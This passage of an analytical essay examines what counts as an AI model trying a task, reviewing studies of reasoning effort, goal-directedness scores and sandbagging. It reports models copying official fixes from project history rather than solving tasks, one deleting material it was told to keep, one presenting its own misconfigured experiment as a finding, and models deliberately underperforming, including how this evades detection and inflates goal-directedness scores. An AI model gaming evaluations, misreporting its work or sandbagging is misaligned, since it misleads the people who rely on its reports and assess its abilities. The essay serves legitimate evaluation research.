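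As it stands, the candidate definition could count the refusal in this case as an attempt to add, because the representation of the sum may well drive the output even though the model doesn't give a sum. If the model replies "I can't help with arithmetic", the representation of arithmetic helped to produce the word "arithmetic". Replacing it with a representation of translation might change the reply to "I can't help with translation".

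The definition therefore has to say that the state drives the output *towards doing the task*. This gives the right result, but it again relies on the idea of an output directed at a task, and Harding and Sharadin needed a separate test to identify such outputs.

### One task mentioned and another requested

The prompt "Translate into French: Add 23 and 34" mentions addition but requests a translation, and a probe might find both tasks. *Get my drift?* (2024) detects hidden instructions in documents by comparing a model's activations after it reads only the user's task with its activations after it also reads the document. The difference can reveal that a second task has appeared, but that alone doesn't show which of the two the model will do.

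Models sometimes take up the wrong goal. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024) asked models to choose an instruction from a list, and they often carried out a listed instruction instead of choosing one. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave 13 models an instruction after filling the conversation with examples of the opposite behaviour. The models followed the instruction at rates ranging from 1 to 99 percent.

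Patching could help show which task a model took up. Suppose we replace the activations for "Add" with those for "Multiply". If the model was translating, the French verb should change. If it was doing the sum, 57 should become 782. The patch affects the output in both cases, so an evaluator has to look at how the output changes.

Researchers usually identify task vectors by copying activations into a new prompt, which shows what a state can do in a new setting. But if they copied the activations for "Add" into a bare prompt containing two numbers, the model might print the sum even if it had been translating in the original run. To find out what the state was doing in the original run, they have to change it there.

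### Finding the state in a model that fails

A substitute for trying must be detectable even in a model that may lack the ability to do the task, but the usual methods rely on correct answers. Researchers extract function vectors from prompts the model answers correctly, and they identify the important attention heads by how much they raise the probability of the right answer. A model that never multiplies correctly provides no such prompts. Bigoulaeva and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that a model unable to do a task may not represent the instruction for it, so they check that the model can do the task before looking for that representation. If an evaluator found no state for multiplication in a model that can't multiply, they couldn't tell whether the model wasn't trying or the method had failed for lack of correct answers.

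Bigoulaeva and colleagues also measure whether an answer is of the right type, even if it is wrong, which could avoid this problem. If the instruction asks for an animal's colour, for example, any colour counts. For arithmetic, the type would have to be narrower than "a number", since a model that replies "50" to everything would pass. Suppose a model answers 23 × 34 with 752 and makes similar near misses on other products. If replacing one internal state makes the model give near misses for the corresponding sums instead, that state probably carried the task of multiplying. But an evaluator can recognise 752 as a failed product only by comparing explanations of the model's answers across many queries, as Harding and Sharadin propose.

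## Reasoning effort and computation spent

On the fourth candidate, a model tries to do a task when it spends computation on it, and tries harder when it spends more. Trying would then come in degrees, which a yes-or-no substitute does not allow. Developers encourage this idea by calling one of their controls "effort". Comparing explanations across many queries is slow, but anyone can count the tokens in a reasoning trace, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer.

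People use "effort" for the number of reasoning tokens a model writes, the setting a user picks, and the computation that helps produce the answer. These can differ. Suppose a user selects high effort and asks for 23 + 34. The model writes 400 reasoning tokens, although it had already computed 57 by the time it finished reading the question. The setting was high and the reasoning was long for such an easy sum, but almost none of the computation helped produce the answer.

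### How each kind of effort is produced and measured

Reasoning models learn to write long working because their training rewards right answers. Researchers usually measure this working in tokens rather than seconds. The cognitive scientist Andrea de Varda explains in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a model puts into a problem.

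Counting tokens becomes harder when a system runs the model several times. Test-time compute is the computation used to run a model, as opposed to training it. Developers can increase it by making one trace longer or by sampling several traces and taking the most common answer. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) therefore counts tokens in two ways. If a system samples traces of 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens, the total count is 2,000, but the sequential count is 1,000, the length of the longest trace, because the traces can run in parallel. Neither number is obviously a measure of the model's effort, since a developer decided to run it three times.

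The effort setting works differently from model to model. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) describes several methods. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the prompt. Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. Kimi K3's developers penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for the problem, and Inkling's developers trained it with a numerical effort value and a penalty for each token. So "high" means different things in different models, and none of these methods guarantees that it will do better than "low" on a particular problem.

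There is no standard measure of useful computation, meaning computation that makes a right answer more likely. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, call the token count a coarse proxy and mention a finer one, based on how much of the network's depth each token uses. The words in a reasoning trace aren't a reliable guide either. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, cites earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens could replace written reasoning on some tasks. The network still performs another pass of computation for each filler token.

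Agarwal and colleagues compared longer and shorter traces for the same problems. On easy problems, DeepSeek-R1's shorter traces were right 95 percent of the time and its longer ones 72 percent. But on hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right 22 percent of the time with short traces and 45 percent with long ones. A trace may grow long because the model has already gone wrong, just as a person who has lost track of a calculation takes longer over it, so the DeepSeek-R1 result doesn't show that the extra tokens did harm.

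### Trace length and human response times

If a model's traces were longer on problems that take people longer, that would be some reason to treat the traces as a record of work. De Varda and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types, and compared people's response times with the length of the models' traces. Arithmetic had the shortest response times and traces, and puzzles that involve inferring how one coloured grid turns into another had the longest. According to Hu and Wang, the correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 across the types, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

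Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that a correlation doesn't show that the tokens help the model solve the problem. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on six of the tasks, including a condition with no trace, and accuracy barely changed on five. The model also wrote about as many tokens when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, though people took longer to add the two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn from data in which harder problems have longer solutions, and reproduce that pattern without working harder.

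The objection is strong against treating every token as useful, but weaker as evidence that traces don't respond to difficulty. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as those without and with carrying, and found that models used more tokens on the harder group in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, so this result is compatible with Vankov and colleagues' finding about one- and two-digit sums. De Varda and colleagues have replied to their critics that the match concerns how demanding problems are, and that people and models may still solve them by different steps.

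Arthur tried to rule out the possibility that models had just learned which problems look hard. A syllogism's form can reveal its difficulty, so Arthur used short stories that require choosing the better of two explanations for what happened. With 120 people and 160 stories, and after controlling for text length, the correlations between the number of tokens a model generated and people's response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step, which was not significantly different from the result for DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. Trace length therefore correlates with human response time even when a problem's form reveals little about its difficulty, but most of the variation in trace length has some other source. Some of it is chance, since averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B raised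 its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

As evidence of trying, the match shows at most that a model tends to use more computation on harder problems, and it doesn't show what that computation is for.

### A ceiling or a multiplier

Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting changes the match with human response times. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at every setting, and the correlation within tasks also barely changed.

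The effort setting had surprisingly little effect on the length of the traces. Average token counts were almost identical at low and high effort on arithmetic, and differed only modestly on longer problems. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how much a model may write, while training has already fixed how much it will write for a given problem, so raising the limit has no effect when the model is already well below it.

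The unchanged correlations support a ceiling less than they seem to. Hu and Wang took logarithms of the token counts before computing the correlations within tasks. If high effort had exactly doubled the length of every trace, each logarithm would have risen by the same amount and the correlations would not have changed. Stable correlations are therefore to be expected from a multiplier as well as from a ceiling. The evidence for a ceiling is the token counts themselves. Hu and Wang also acknowledge that the statistical tests were inconclusive, leaning only slightly towards no effect.

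Sun and colleagues found a much stronger effect in newer models. They tested eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna) and Claude Sonnet 5, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, command-line tasks, and repairs to real software. To avoid confusing higher spending with harder problems, they looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every setting. Even on these, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest in the most extreme case. For GPT-5.6-sol, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 on the command-line tasks and by 4.5 on the software repairs.

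If effort were a ceiling, we would not expect this, because an easy task should stay below the limit however high the limit was set. Sun and colleagues say effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier, although the varying ratios suggest the multiplier is only roughly fixed.

The two findings may differ partly because of the tasks. An agent takes many steps, and each call to the model includes the history of the steps so far. On software repairs that it solved at every effort setting, GPT-5.6-sol made about 15 calls at low effort and 28 at extra high. The cost of reading this history rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task, as the total cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Hu and Wang counted only the tokens in a single trace, which doesn't involve rereading a history across calls.

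The tasks can't explain everything, because the effort setting also has a large effect on some short decisions. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that GPT-5's reasoning cost in a choice task of one to twelve steps rose nearly thirtyfold from minimal to low effort and more than a hundredfold from minimal to medium. Differences in training are therefore probably part of the explanation. No model appears in both Hu and Wang's study and Sun and colleagues', so nobody has yet separated the effects of task and training. Running GPT-OSS on the software repairs and GPT-5.6 on the arithmetic could do so.

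### Solved at low effort, lost at high

Sun and colleagues found many cases in which a model failed a task at higher effort that it had solved at lower effort. When they raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra high effort on the command-line tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

Much of this could be luck, because Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting. A task that a model has an even chance of solving at both settings will look like a loss in a quarter of such comparisons. They also examined 113 long programming tasks with four runs at each setting, and counted a loss only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and extra high. But they report that these losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, so they don't claim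 that higher effort made any particular task harder.

Some individual runs suggest how extra work could go wrong. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive information from a software project. At maximum effort, it did more checking than at a lower setting, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted something the task required it to preserve. The lower-effort run passed. In the ordinary sense of trying, a person can also try harder and do worse, for example by ruining a soup with one more ingredient.

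Models are also poor at judging in advance how much effort they need. When Sun and colleagues let models choose a setting from the task description, the results were not consistently better than choosing settings at random. A cruder policy started at the lowest setting and retried at the highest only if a separate check showed that the first attempt had failed. On the command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success from 83.0 percent at fixed top effort to 88.6 percent and cut the cost by 17 percent. However, the policy gives the model a second chance and needs a reliable check, which users often lack.

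### Sharing effort across an exam

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning models exams in which they had to decide where to direct their effort. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the points for each question shown and one token budget for the whole exam. The models were told to score as many points as possible and could skip questions, take them in any order and come back to them.

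The seven models mostly worked through the questions in order. On exams with 20 questions, later questions got far fewer tokens, with a correlation of −0.48 between position and tokens received. The correlation between points and tokens was only 0.11. The models also used about a third of their tokens on questions that they had failed when given each one separately with a large budget. When told to plan their budget, the five smaller models worked on 54 percent of the questions in the longest exams instead of 40 percent, but they did not favour the questions worth more points.

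Human chess players seem to ration their thinking better. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues examined more than 12 million games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) and found that players thought longer in positions where extra thinking helped more. This pattern was stronger among more skilled players. The comparison is loose, because chess players have practised with a clock and nobody gave Fan and colleagues' exams to people.

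Fan and colleagues counted an exam question as a substantive attempt if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or returned to it. They used this rule to separate questions the model had worked on from those it had only mentioned. The rule is reasonable for competition mathematics, but under it, a model that adds 23 and 34 in one short line would not count as having attempted the sum.

A model can spend no tokens on an exam question and still be trying to do well in the exam. Similarly, a student who spends an hour on the first problem and never reaches the last may be trying desperately to pass. Dividing the time poorly is evidence about the student's skill at taking exams, but it is little evidence about whether the student could have solved the last problem.

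### The puzzles of 2025

In June 2025, a study from Apple reported that reasoning models reduced their effort when problems became hard enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves:

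| Disks | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 255 | 1,023 | 4,095 | 32,767 |

As the puzzles grew, models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at first wrote longer traces. The traces began to shorten near the size at which accuracy collapsed to almost zero, although most were well below the length limit. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the models were given a correct algorithm.

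Perhaps the models could not carry out so many steps without a mistake. This fits the finding that the algorithm didn't help, since knowing the method doesn't prevent slips. A model that gets each move right 99.7 percent of the time would complete 31 moves in about 91 percent of attempts, 255 moves in about 46 percent and 1,023 in about 5 percent. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a collapse, but it doesn't explain why the traces became shorter.

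Giving up would explain the drop in tokens, since a model might find the puzzle too hard and stop early. But in Claude's traces on hard puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues often saw it settle on an early wrong solution and use up tokens without recovering, which looks more like being stuck than giving up. The drop was also smaller in Claude than in o3-mini, so one explanation may not cover both.

The models may also have declined to write out thousands of moves, as many people would. This is plausible for 12 disks or more, but it doesn't explain why the models began to struggle at around 8 disks, where the answer has 255 moves, or why Claude failed a river-crossing puzzle whose solution had only 11. Shojaee and colleagues also kept only replies that followed the required format, including a list of moves, which would tend to exclude open refusals from the analysis. A model could still have given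 a short or careless list to avoid the work.

Slips in execution seem to be the best explanation for the first failures, and declining may have contributed on the largest puzzles. A model that slipped tried and failed, and one that gave up tried for a while, but one that declined never attempted the full solution, so its failure shows little about its ability. A fall in the number of tokens is compatible with all three.

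These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old. Today's agents can also avoid writing out the moves themselves by writing a program of a few lines that prints them for a Tower of Hanoi of any size. Whether that counts as solving the puzzle depends on whether the task was to produce the moves or to work through them unaided. On other hard problems, later models benefit from long reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-terra correctly answered 7 percent of questions from a 2026 mathematics competition with reasoning switched off, 90 percent at low effort and 97 percent at extra-high effort.

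### Reading the answer instead of working it out

More reasoning effort can also change what a model does. Sun and colleagues tested models on software repairs from real projects, and each project's stored history could contain the official repair. A model could look there instead of working out a repair itself. GPT-5.6-sol did so on 7 of 44 tasks (15.9 percent) at low effort and 33 (75.0 percent) at extra high, the highest setting they tested for it.

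Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. The model still tried to find fixes online but could no longer get them.

| GPT-5.6-sol | Low effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reference fix, original version | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Solved the task, original version | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Tried to look up a fix online, corrected version | 9.1% | 68.2% |
| Solved the task, corrected version | 59.1% | 59.1% |

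Extra effort seems to make GPT-5.6-sol better at repairing software in the original version, but the improvement disappears in the corrected version. Much of the apparent benefit probably came from access to the answers. However, with only 44 tasks and one run each, the test could have missed a modest real improvement. The scoring also treats any repair that cost more than $5 as a failure, which may penalise high effort. Kimi K3 did improve in the corrected version, from 54.5 percent at low effort to 70.5 percent at maximum.

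Longer runs give a model more opportunities to come across the fix, but a rough calculation suggests that this alone does not explain the increase. If every call carried the same chance of reading the fix, going from 15 calls to 28 would raise the share of tasks in which the model reads it from 15.9 percent to about 28 percent, far short of the observed 75 percent. The chance may differ between calls, however. The model may search for the answer late in a run, as a form of checking, and shorter runs may end before it does. In one run at extra-high effort, GPT-5.6-sol first repaired the program itself, then searched the history, found the official repair, copied it over its own work and checked that the two files matched. With reasoning switched off, the same model solved the same task without looking for the official repair.

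An evaluator has to distinguish the amount of effort, meaning how much computation a model uses, from what that computation is directed at. Someone who doubles their time on a crossword by searching for the published solution has put in more effort, but most of the extra effort did not go into solving clues.

GPT-5.6-sol may still have been trying to repair the software when it copied a fix. A programmer who copies a known repair is still trying to get the program working, and this is often sensible in ordinary work. If the ability in question is repairing software with whatever is available, these runs are attempts and their successes count. But a copied fix, even a successful one, isn't evidence of the ability to work out a repair from the code, much like the 57 that the prompt dictates in Harding and Sharadin's example.

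### Whether effort could be trying

Of the three things called effort, the setting is the least suited to count as trying. The user chooses it, often once for hundreds of tasks, and it stays the same whether the model is adding numbers, refusing a request or writing a worksheet, so it is a background condition. Useful computation is also a poor candidate, because one can identify it only by its contribution to right answers, and a model that tried and failed might have done none. The remaining candidate is the computation a model spends, which in practice means its reasoning tokens.

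These meet some of the requirements for a substitute. A model can write many and still fail, the number varies from one occasion to another, and nobody needs to know whether the model has the ability in order to count them. (The count may have to come from the bill, since some developers hide the traces.) But a number of tokens has no aim. The following cases all begin with a request for 23 + 34:

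| What the model does | Reasoning tokens | Aimed at adding? |
|---|---|---|
| Prints 57 at once | none | yes |
| Checks the sum five ways, then prints 57 | many | yes |
| Considers at length whether it may do arithmetic, then refuses | many | no |
| Continues with more questions, as a worksheet would | none | no |

A model could plausibly reason at length before refusing an addition problem, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found that reasoning models can decide whether to refuse while reasoning. A sandbagging model might also use hundreds of tokens to devise a convincing wrong answer. If the number of tokens measured trying, both would count as determined attempts to add.

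Immediate answers raise the opposite problem, because a model can try without any reasoning effort. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-sol answered 55 percent of the competition questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 80 percent, slightly more than its 72 percent at low effort. It would be absurd to say that the models didn't try to answer. Counting all tokens, instead of only the hidden ones, would include any working in the visible replies, but it wouldn't separate short answers from refusals. Any threshold low enough to count a bare "57" as trying would also count "I can't help with that".

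Agents show the same problem on a larger scale. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna made about 5 calls at low effort and more than 21 with reasoning switched off, and the run without reasoning cost over four times as much. Someone who looked only at reasoning tokens would conclude that the model made no effort in that run, even though it took many more steps.

Long reasoning about a trivial sum raises a different doubt, about whether tokens measure how hard a model tries. Vankov and colleagues drew attention to long traces for problems as simple as 2 + 2. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that in one case DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more reasoning tokens to square a number than to do a task that combined adding and squaring. A person who spent ten minutes on 2 + 2 might be anxious or suspect a trick, but we wouldn't usually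 say they were trying harder than someone who answered "four" right away. A model's extra tokens may just be a habit from training.

The amount of computation spent is therefore a better candidate measure of how hard a model tries than of whether it tries. Even to measure how hard it tries, an evaluator must first establish by other means that the computation was aimed at the task, and then discount the part that contributed nothing to it. The amount also doesn't show how much more the model could have done, which depends on the capabilities it left unused.

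The amount still matters to claims about ability. On the 113 long programming tasks, GPT-5.6-luna succeeded at least once in two runs 2.8 percent of the time at low effort and 70.6 percent of the time at extra-high effort. The low-effort runs may well have been attempts too, so a claim about this ability, like the one about multiplying eight-digit numbers, should include the effort setting.

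## How fully a model uses what it can do

The fifth candidate defines how hard a model tries as the share of its capability that it uses. A weak model that uses all of its capability therefore tries harder than a strong model that uses only part of its own. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this idea as goal-directedness, a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

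### The formula

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (return at full use of capability − random return)

The return is the model's score on a task, averaged over many runs. The random return is what an agent would get by choosing its actions at random. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and a random pair from the set makes a tower of 15 cm on average. If the model used its abilities fully it would build 18 cm, and in fact it builds 17:

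(17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15) ≈ 0.67

A score of 1 means full use of capability, 0 means no better than random, and a negative score means worse than random. A score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated what the model can do.

The 18 cm is the height this model would reach with its own skill at measuring and comparing blocks, and a taller tower may be possible. A less skilled model that could reach only 16 cm would score 1 by building 16 cm. A model can therefore try as hard as possible and still do badly, and any substitute for trying has to allow for this.

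However, the formula leaves goal-directedness undefined for a model with no ability at the task. If full use of the model's capability would get it no further than random choice, the denominator is zero. But a model that can't multiply at all might still try to multiply, as a person who has never touched a piano can still try to play a sonata.

### The blocks experiment

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-only world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. A single reading of an 8 cm block was typically off by 0.8 cm, the average of four readings by 0.4 cm and the average of sixteen by 0.2 cm, so each extra reading helped less than the one before.

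There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: build those two towers as well, although each action has a 20 percent chance of going wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupts.
- Combined: do all of this without being given the heights.

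To estimate what a model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately. In one subtask, the model only had to state the height of one block, and they recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each simulation took a set of real block heights, added an error from the model's record to each, picked the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights, and recorded their real heights. The average estimates what the model would achieve if it measured blocks as accurately during the tower task as in the subtask.

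Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, and their small shortfalls on the tasks that involved measuring could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

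The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a test of persistence, in which a tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model, at least on tasks with blocks.

Having to process a longer text explains at most part of why the Gemini models do worse on the larger task. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves.

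But organising the whole task may be an ability that the subtasks don't test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that competence at subtasks does not reliably add up to competence at the whole. For example, someone who can chop, fry and season may be unable to cook dinner for six, however hard they try. Everitt and colleagues answer that, according to the logs, the models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed, though on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best one. This answer is convincing for the Gemini run, where the model wrote down the step it then skipped, but weaker for runs in which the model never mentioned the step.

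### "Really go for it"

If the score measures something like effort, encouragement should raise it. Everitt and colleagues added "really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions for the information-gathering task, and in another version added "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first prompt improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below the level the researchers predicted for full use of its capability.

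This evidence comes from one model on one task. The prompts may also have worked by showing the model what the user wanted. A surveyor who hears that a rough figure will do takes fewer readings than one who hears that a bridge depends on the result, and both may be doing exactly what the client asked.

Training may also have given the models other goals, such as keeping answers short. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often left out parts of a request under an ordinary prompt, but wrote long, detailed answers when pressed for detail. It suggests that training had penalised long answers. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about their own models, comparing them to animals that balance a goal against saving energy. If a model skips a measurement to be brief, this counts in the score as a failure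 to use its capability, because the formula covers only the goal in the prompt.

### Unused time and money

The models in the blocks experiment are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies. More recent evidence comes from long tasks, in which a model can leave hours or dollars of its budget unused.

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) ran each of 14 models eight times on each of 26 engineering tasks, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents usually decided when to stop, and 91 percent of runs ended with the agent's own final submission. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of what is achievable.

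| Model | Share of time limit used | Average score | Average of best runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% | 54.6 | 68.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 44.2 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 29.1 | 45.6 |
| Inkling | 8% | 1.1 | 3.8 |

Cole and colleagues also varied the time limits for six of the models, all of which did better with more time. The Claude models stopped after about the same share of the time limit, whatever its length. If a model stops after three hours of a four-hour limit, but works for six hours and does better when the limit is eight, it probably could have made more progress when it stopped at three hours. Unlike the subtask method, this compares a model with itself on the same task, so trouble combining the parts can't explain the difference. But a shorter limit could have led the model to choose a less ambitious plan.

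A model that uses more of its available time isn't necessarily using more of its ability. Fable 5.2 stopped earlier than Astra and scored higher. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems, and the two that ran longest, with median times of 19.5 and 13.9 hours, produced some of the weakest work.

Another option is to treat a model's best runs as its capability. Dividing the third column by the fourth then gives 0.80 for Fable 5.2, 0.76 for Astra and 0.71 for Opus 5.5. These ratios don't by themselves show that a model was holding back, because the best of eight runs is partly luck. If Susie throws eight darts and one hits the bullseye, that doesn't show that she was holding back on the other seven.

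Unused resources can also be a sign of poor judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. In both main runs, the agents spent less than half the money, although they could see what they had spent and had been encouraged to use the rest. They also stopped hours early with papers that didn't meet their own standard. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor awareness of resources, which is a lack of ability, though the same behavior in a person would look like slacking. The agents seem more likely to have been unsure what to do next than unwilling to do it, since they had put their papers through dozens of rounds of AI review and responded mainly by adding caveats.

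The same doubt arises over mistakes that a simple check would have caught. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked models to do the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These results show that the work wasn't good enough, but not whether the models were unable to check it or just didn't.

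### The circularity problem

If trying means making full use of one's capability, then under the conditional analysis a model can add if and only if it would add if it made full use of what it can do. An evaluator must already know what the model can do to apply this analysis. The formula has the same problem, because the evaluator can't calculate the score without a figure for full use of capability.

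Everitt and colleagues get that figure from subtasks, which works only if the model does its best on them. Suppose the model that could build 18 cm is content with one reading per block, whether measuring is its only job or part of a larger one. Its errors on the measuring subtask will be large, so the simulation predicts a tower of only 17 cm. The model then builds 17 cm:

(17 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 1

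It appears to be fully goal-directed, though it is using only two thirds of its ability.

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that small subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks. This is plausible because someone who keeps putting off a tax return will usually add two numbers if asked. They also argue that their results support the assumption. If models underused their abilities equally on the subtasks and the whole task, the scores would be close to 1 unless longer text made the models worse. But the scores were not generally close to 1, and longer text did not generally make the models worse.

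That argument shows that the models did better on the parts than on the whole, but not that they did their best on the parts. In one published transcript, Gemini 1.5 Flash only had to find the height of a single block. It took three readings and submitted their average, although the prompt said there was no limit. Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings in this subtask as a second measure of goal-directedness. If that number reflects how hard a model is trying, the subtask can't measure only what the model can do.

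The assumption therefore resolves the circularity in only one direction. If the subtasks underestimate a model's capability, the true share it uses is lower than its score. A score clearly below 1 is good evidence that the model left some capability unused, provided it wasn't just bad at combining the parts, but a score of 1 doesn't show that it did its best, because it may have held back on the subtasks as well as the full task.

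Splitting a task into subtasks too small for a half-hearted effort doesn't ensure that a model attempts them. Adding 23 and 34, for example, can be split into adding 3 and 4, then 2 and 3, but the model can still refuse to add 3 and 4, or continue the prompt as a worksheet. To set those replies aside, the evaluator needs some other way to recognise an attempt, such as Harding and Sharadin's test.

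The score can't show whether a model tried in a particular run, because it is based on an average over many runs. A model that builds 18 cm in half its runs and stacks blocks at random in the other half averages 16.5 cm, for a score of 0.5. A model that builds 16.5 cm every time gets the same score. The first model plainly tried in some runs and not in others, but one can see this only by looking at the runs separately.

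### Sandbagging

A model can also accept a task and hold back on purpose. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a second model, after reading the whole transcript, judges that the error was deliberate. The second condition separates sandbagging from inability and from carelessness, such as settling for one reading per block. The first works for test questions, but it would miss a model that sandbagged an essay by deliberately writing a dull one with no errors.

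Models can sandbag. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, cite earlier studies in which models lowered their performance to match weaker systems, and others in which models schemed in specially written scenarios. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when the prompt made them more suspicious that they were being evaluated. Most of this evidence comes from situations researchers designed to elicit the behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

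Detecting whether a model is holding back is difficult. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had one team prepare five models, including two trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team tried to identify those two. At first, it classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly labelled all three normal models as underperforming. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. The underperforming models were only stand-ins for a model that decides for itself to hold back, which might reveal this in its reasoning or might be better at resisting the second team's tests.

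Sandbagging seems easier to remove than to detect. When Taylor and colleagues trained the underperforming models on a single correct example of the task, the models returned to full performance. A model's score after this training is a better estimate of its capability than its score on subtasks without the training. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too. Either those models had not been using their full capability, or the example taught them something, perhaps only the expected format.

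The assumption about small subtasks does not help with sandbagging. A model that puts little effort into large tasks may put more into small ones, but if a model is trying to appear unable to add, failing at 3 + 4 serves that goal as well as failing at 23 + 34. If it underperforms equally on both, it will score 1 for goal-directedness.

A test score can sometimes show both that a model has an ability and that it is holding back. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower less than once in a thousand tests, so a model that scores 10 probably recognises many of the right answers and avoids them. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, its goal-directedness is negative. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to check whether a patient is exaggerating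 an impairment. The method needs no separate measure of capability, so it avoids the circularity. But the small models in the study that were told to underperform tended to favour answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the right ones. An evaluator therefore can't rule out holding back just because a model scores at chance or above.

### Trying hard at something else

A sandbagging model may be working hard to produce a convincing wrong answer. Similarly, a boxer paid to lose isn't trying to win, but may be trying very hard to lose without the crowd noticing.

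The formula can represent this, because the return depends on which goal the evaluator chooses. Suppose a model could get 96 of 100 sums right but aims to get exactly 50 right, and does. If the return is the number of correct sums, and random answers would get none right, its goal-directedness is 50 ÷ 96, or about 0.52. If the return is how close the model comes to 50 correct sums, the same answers score 1. Asking how hard a model is trying therefore only makes sense for a specified goal. Only the model's effort at adding matters to the claim that it can add, so deliberate errors shouldn't count against that claim. They may even support it, since a model often needs to know the right answer to choose a believable wrong one.

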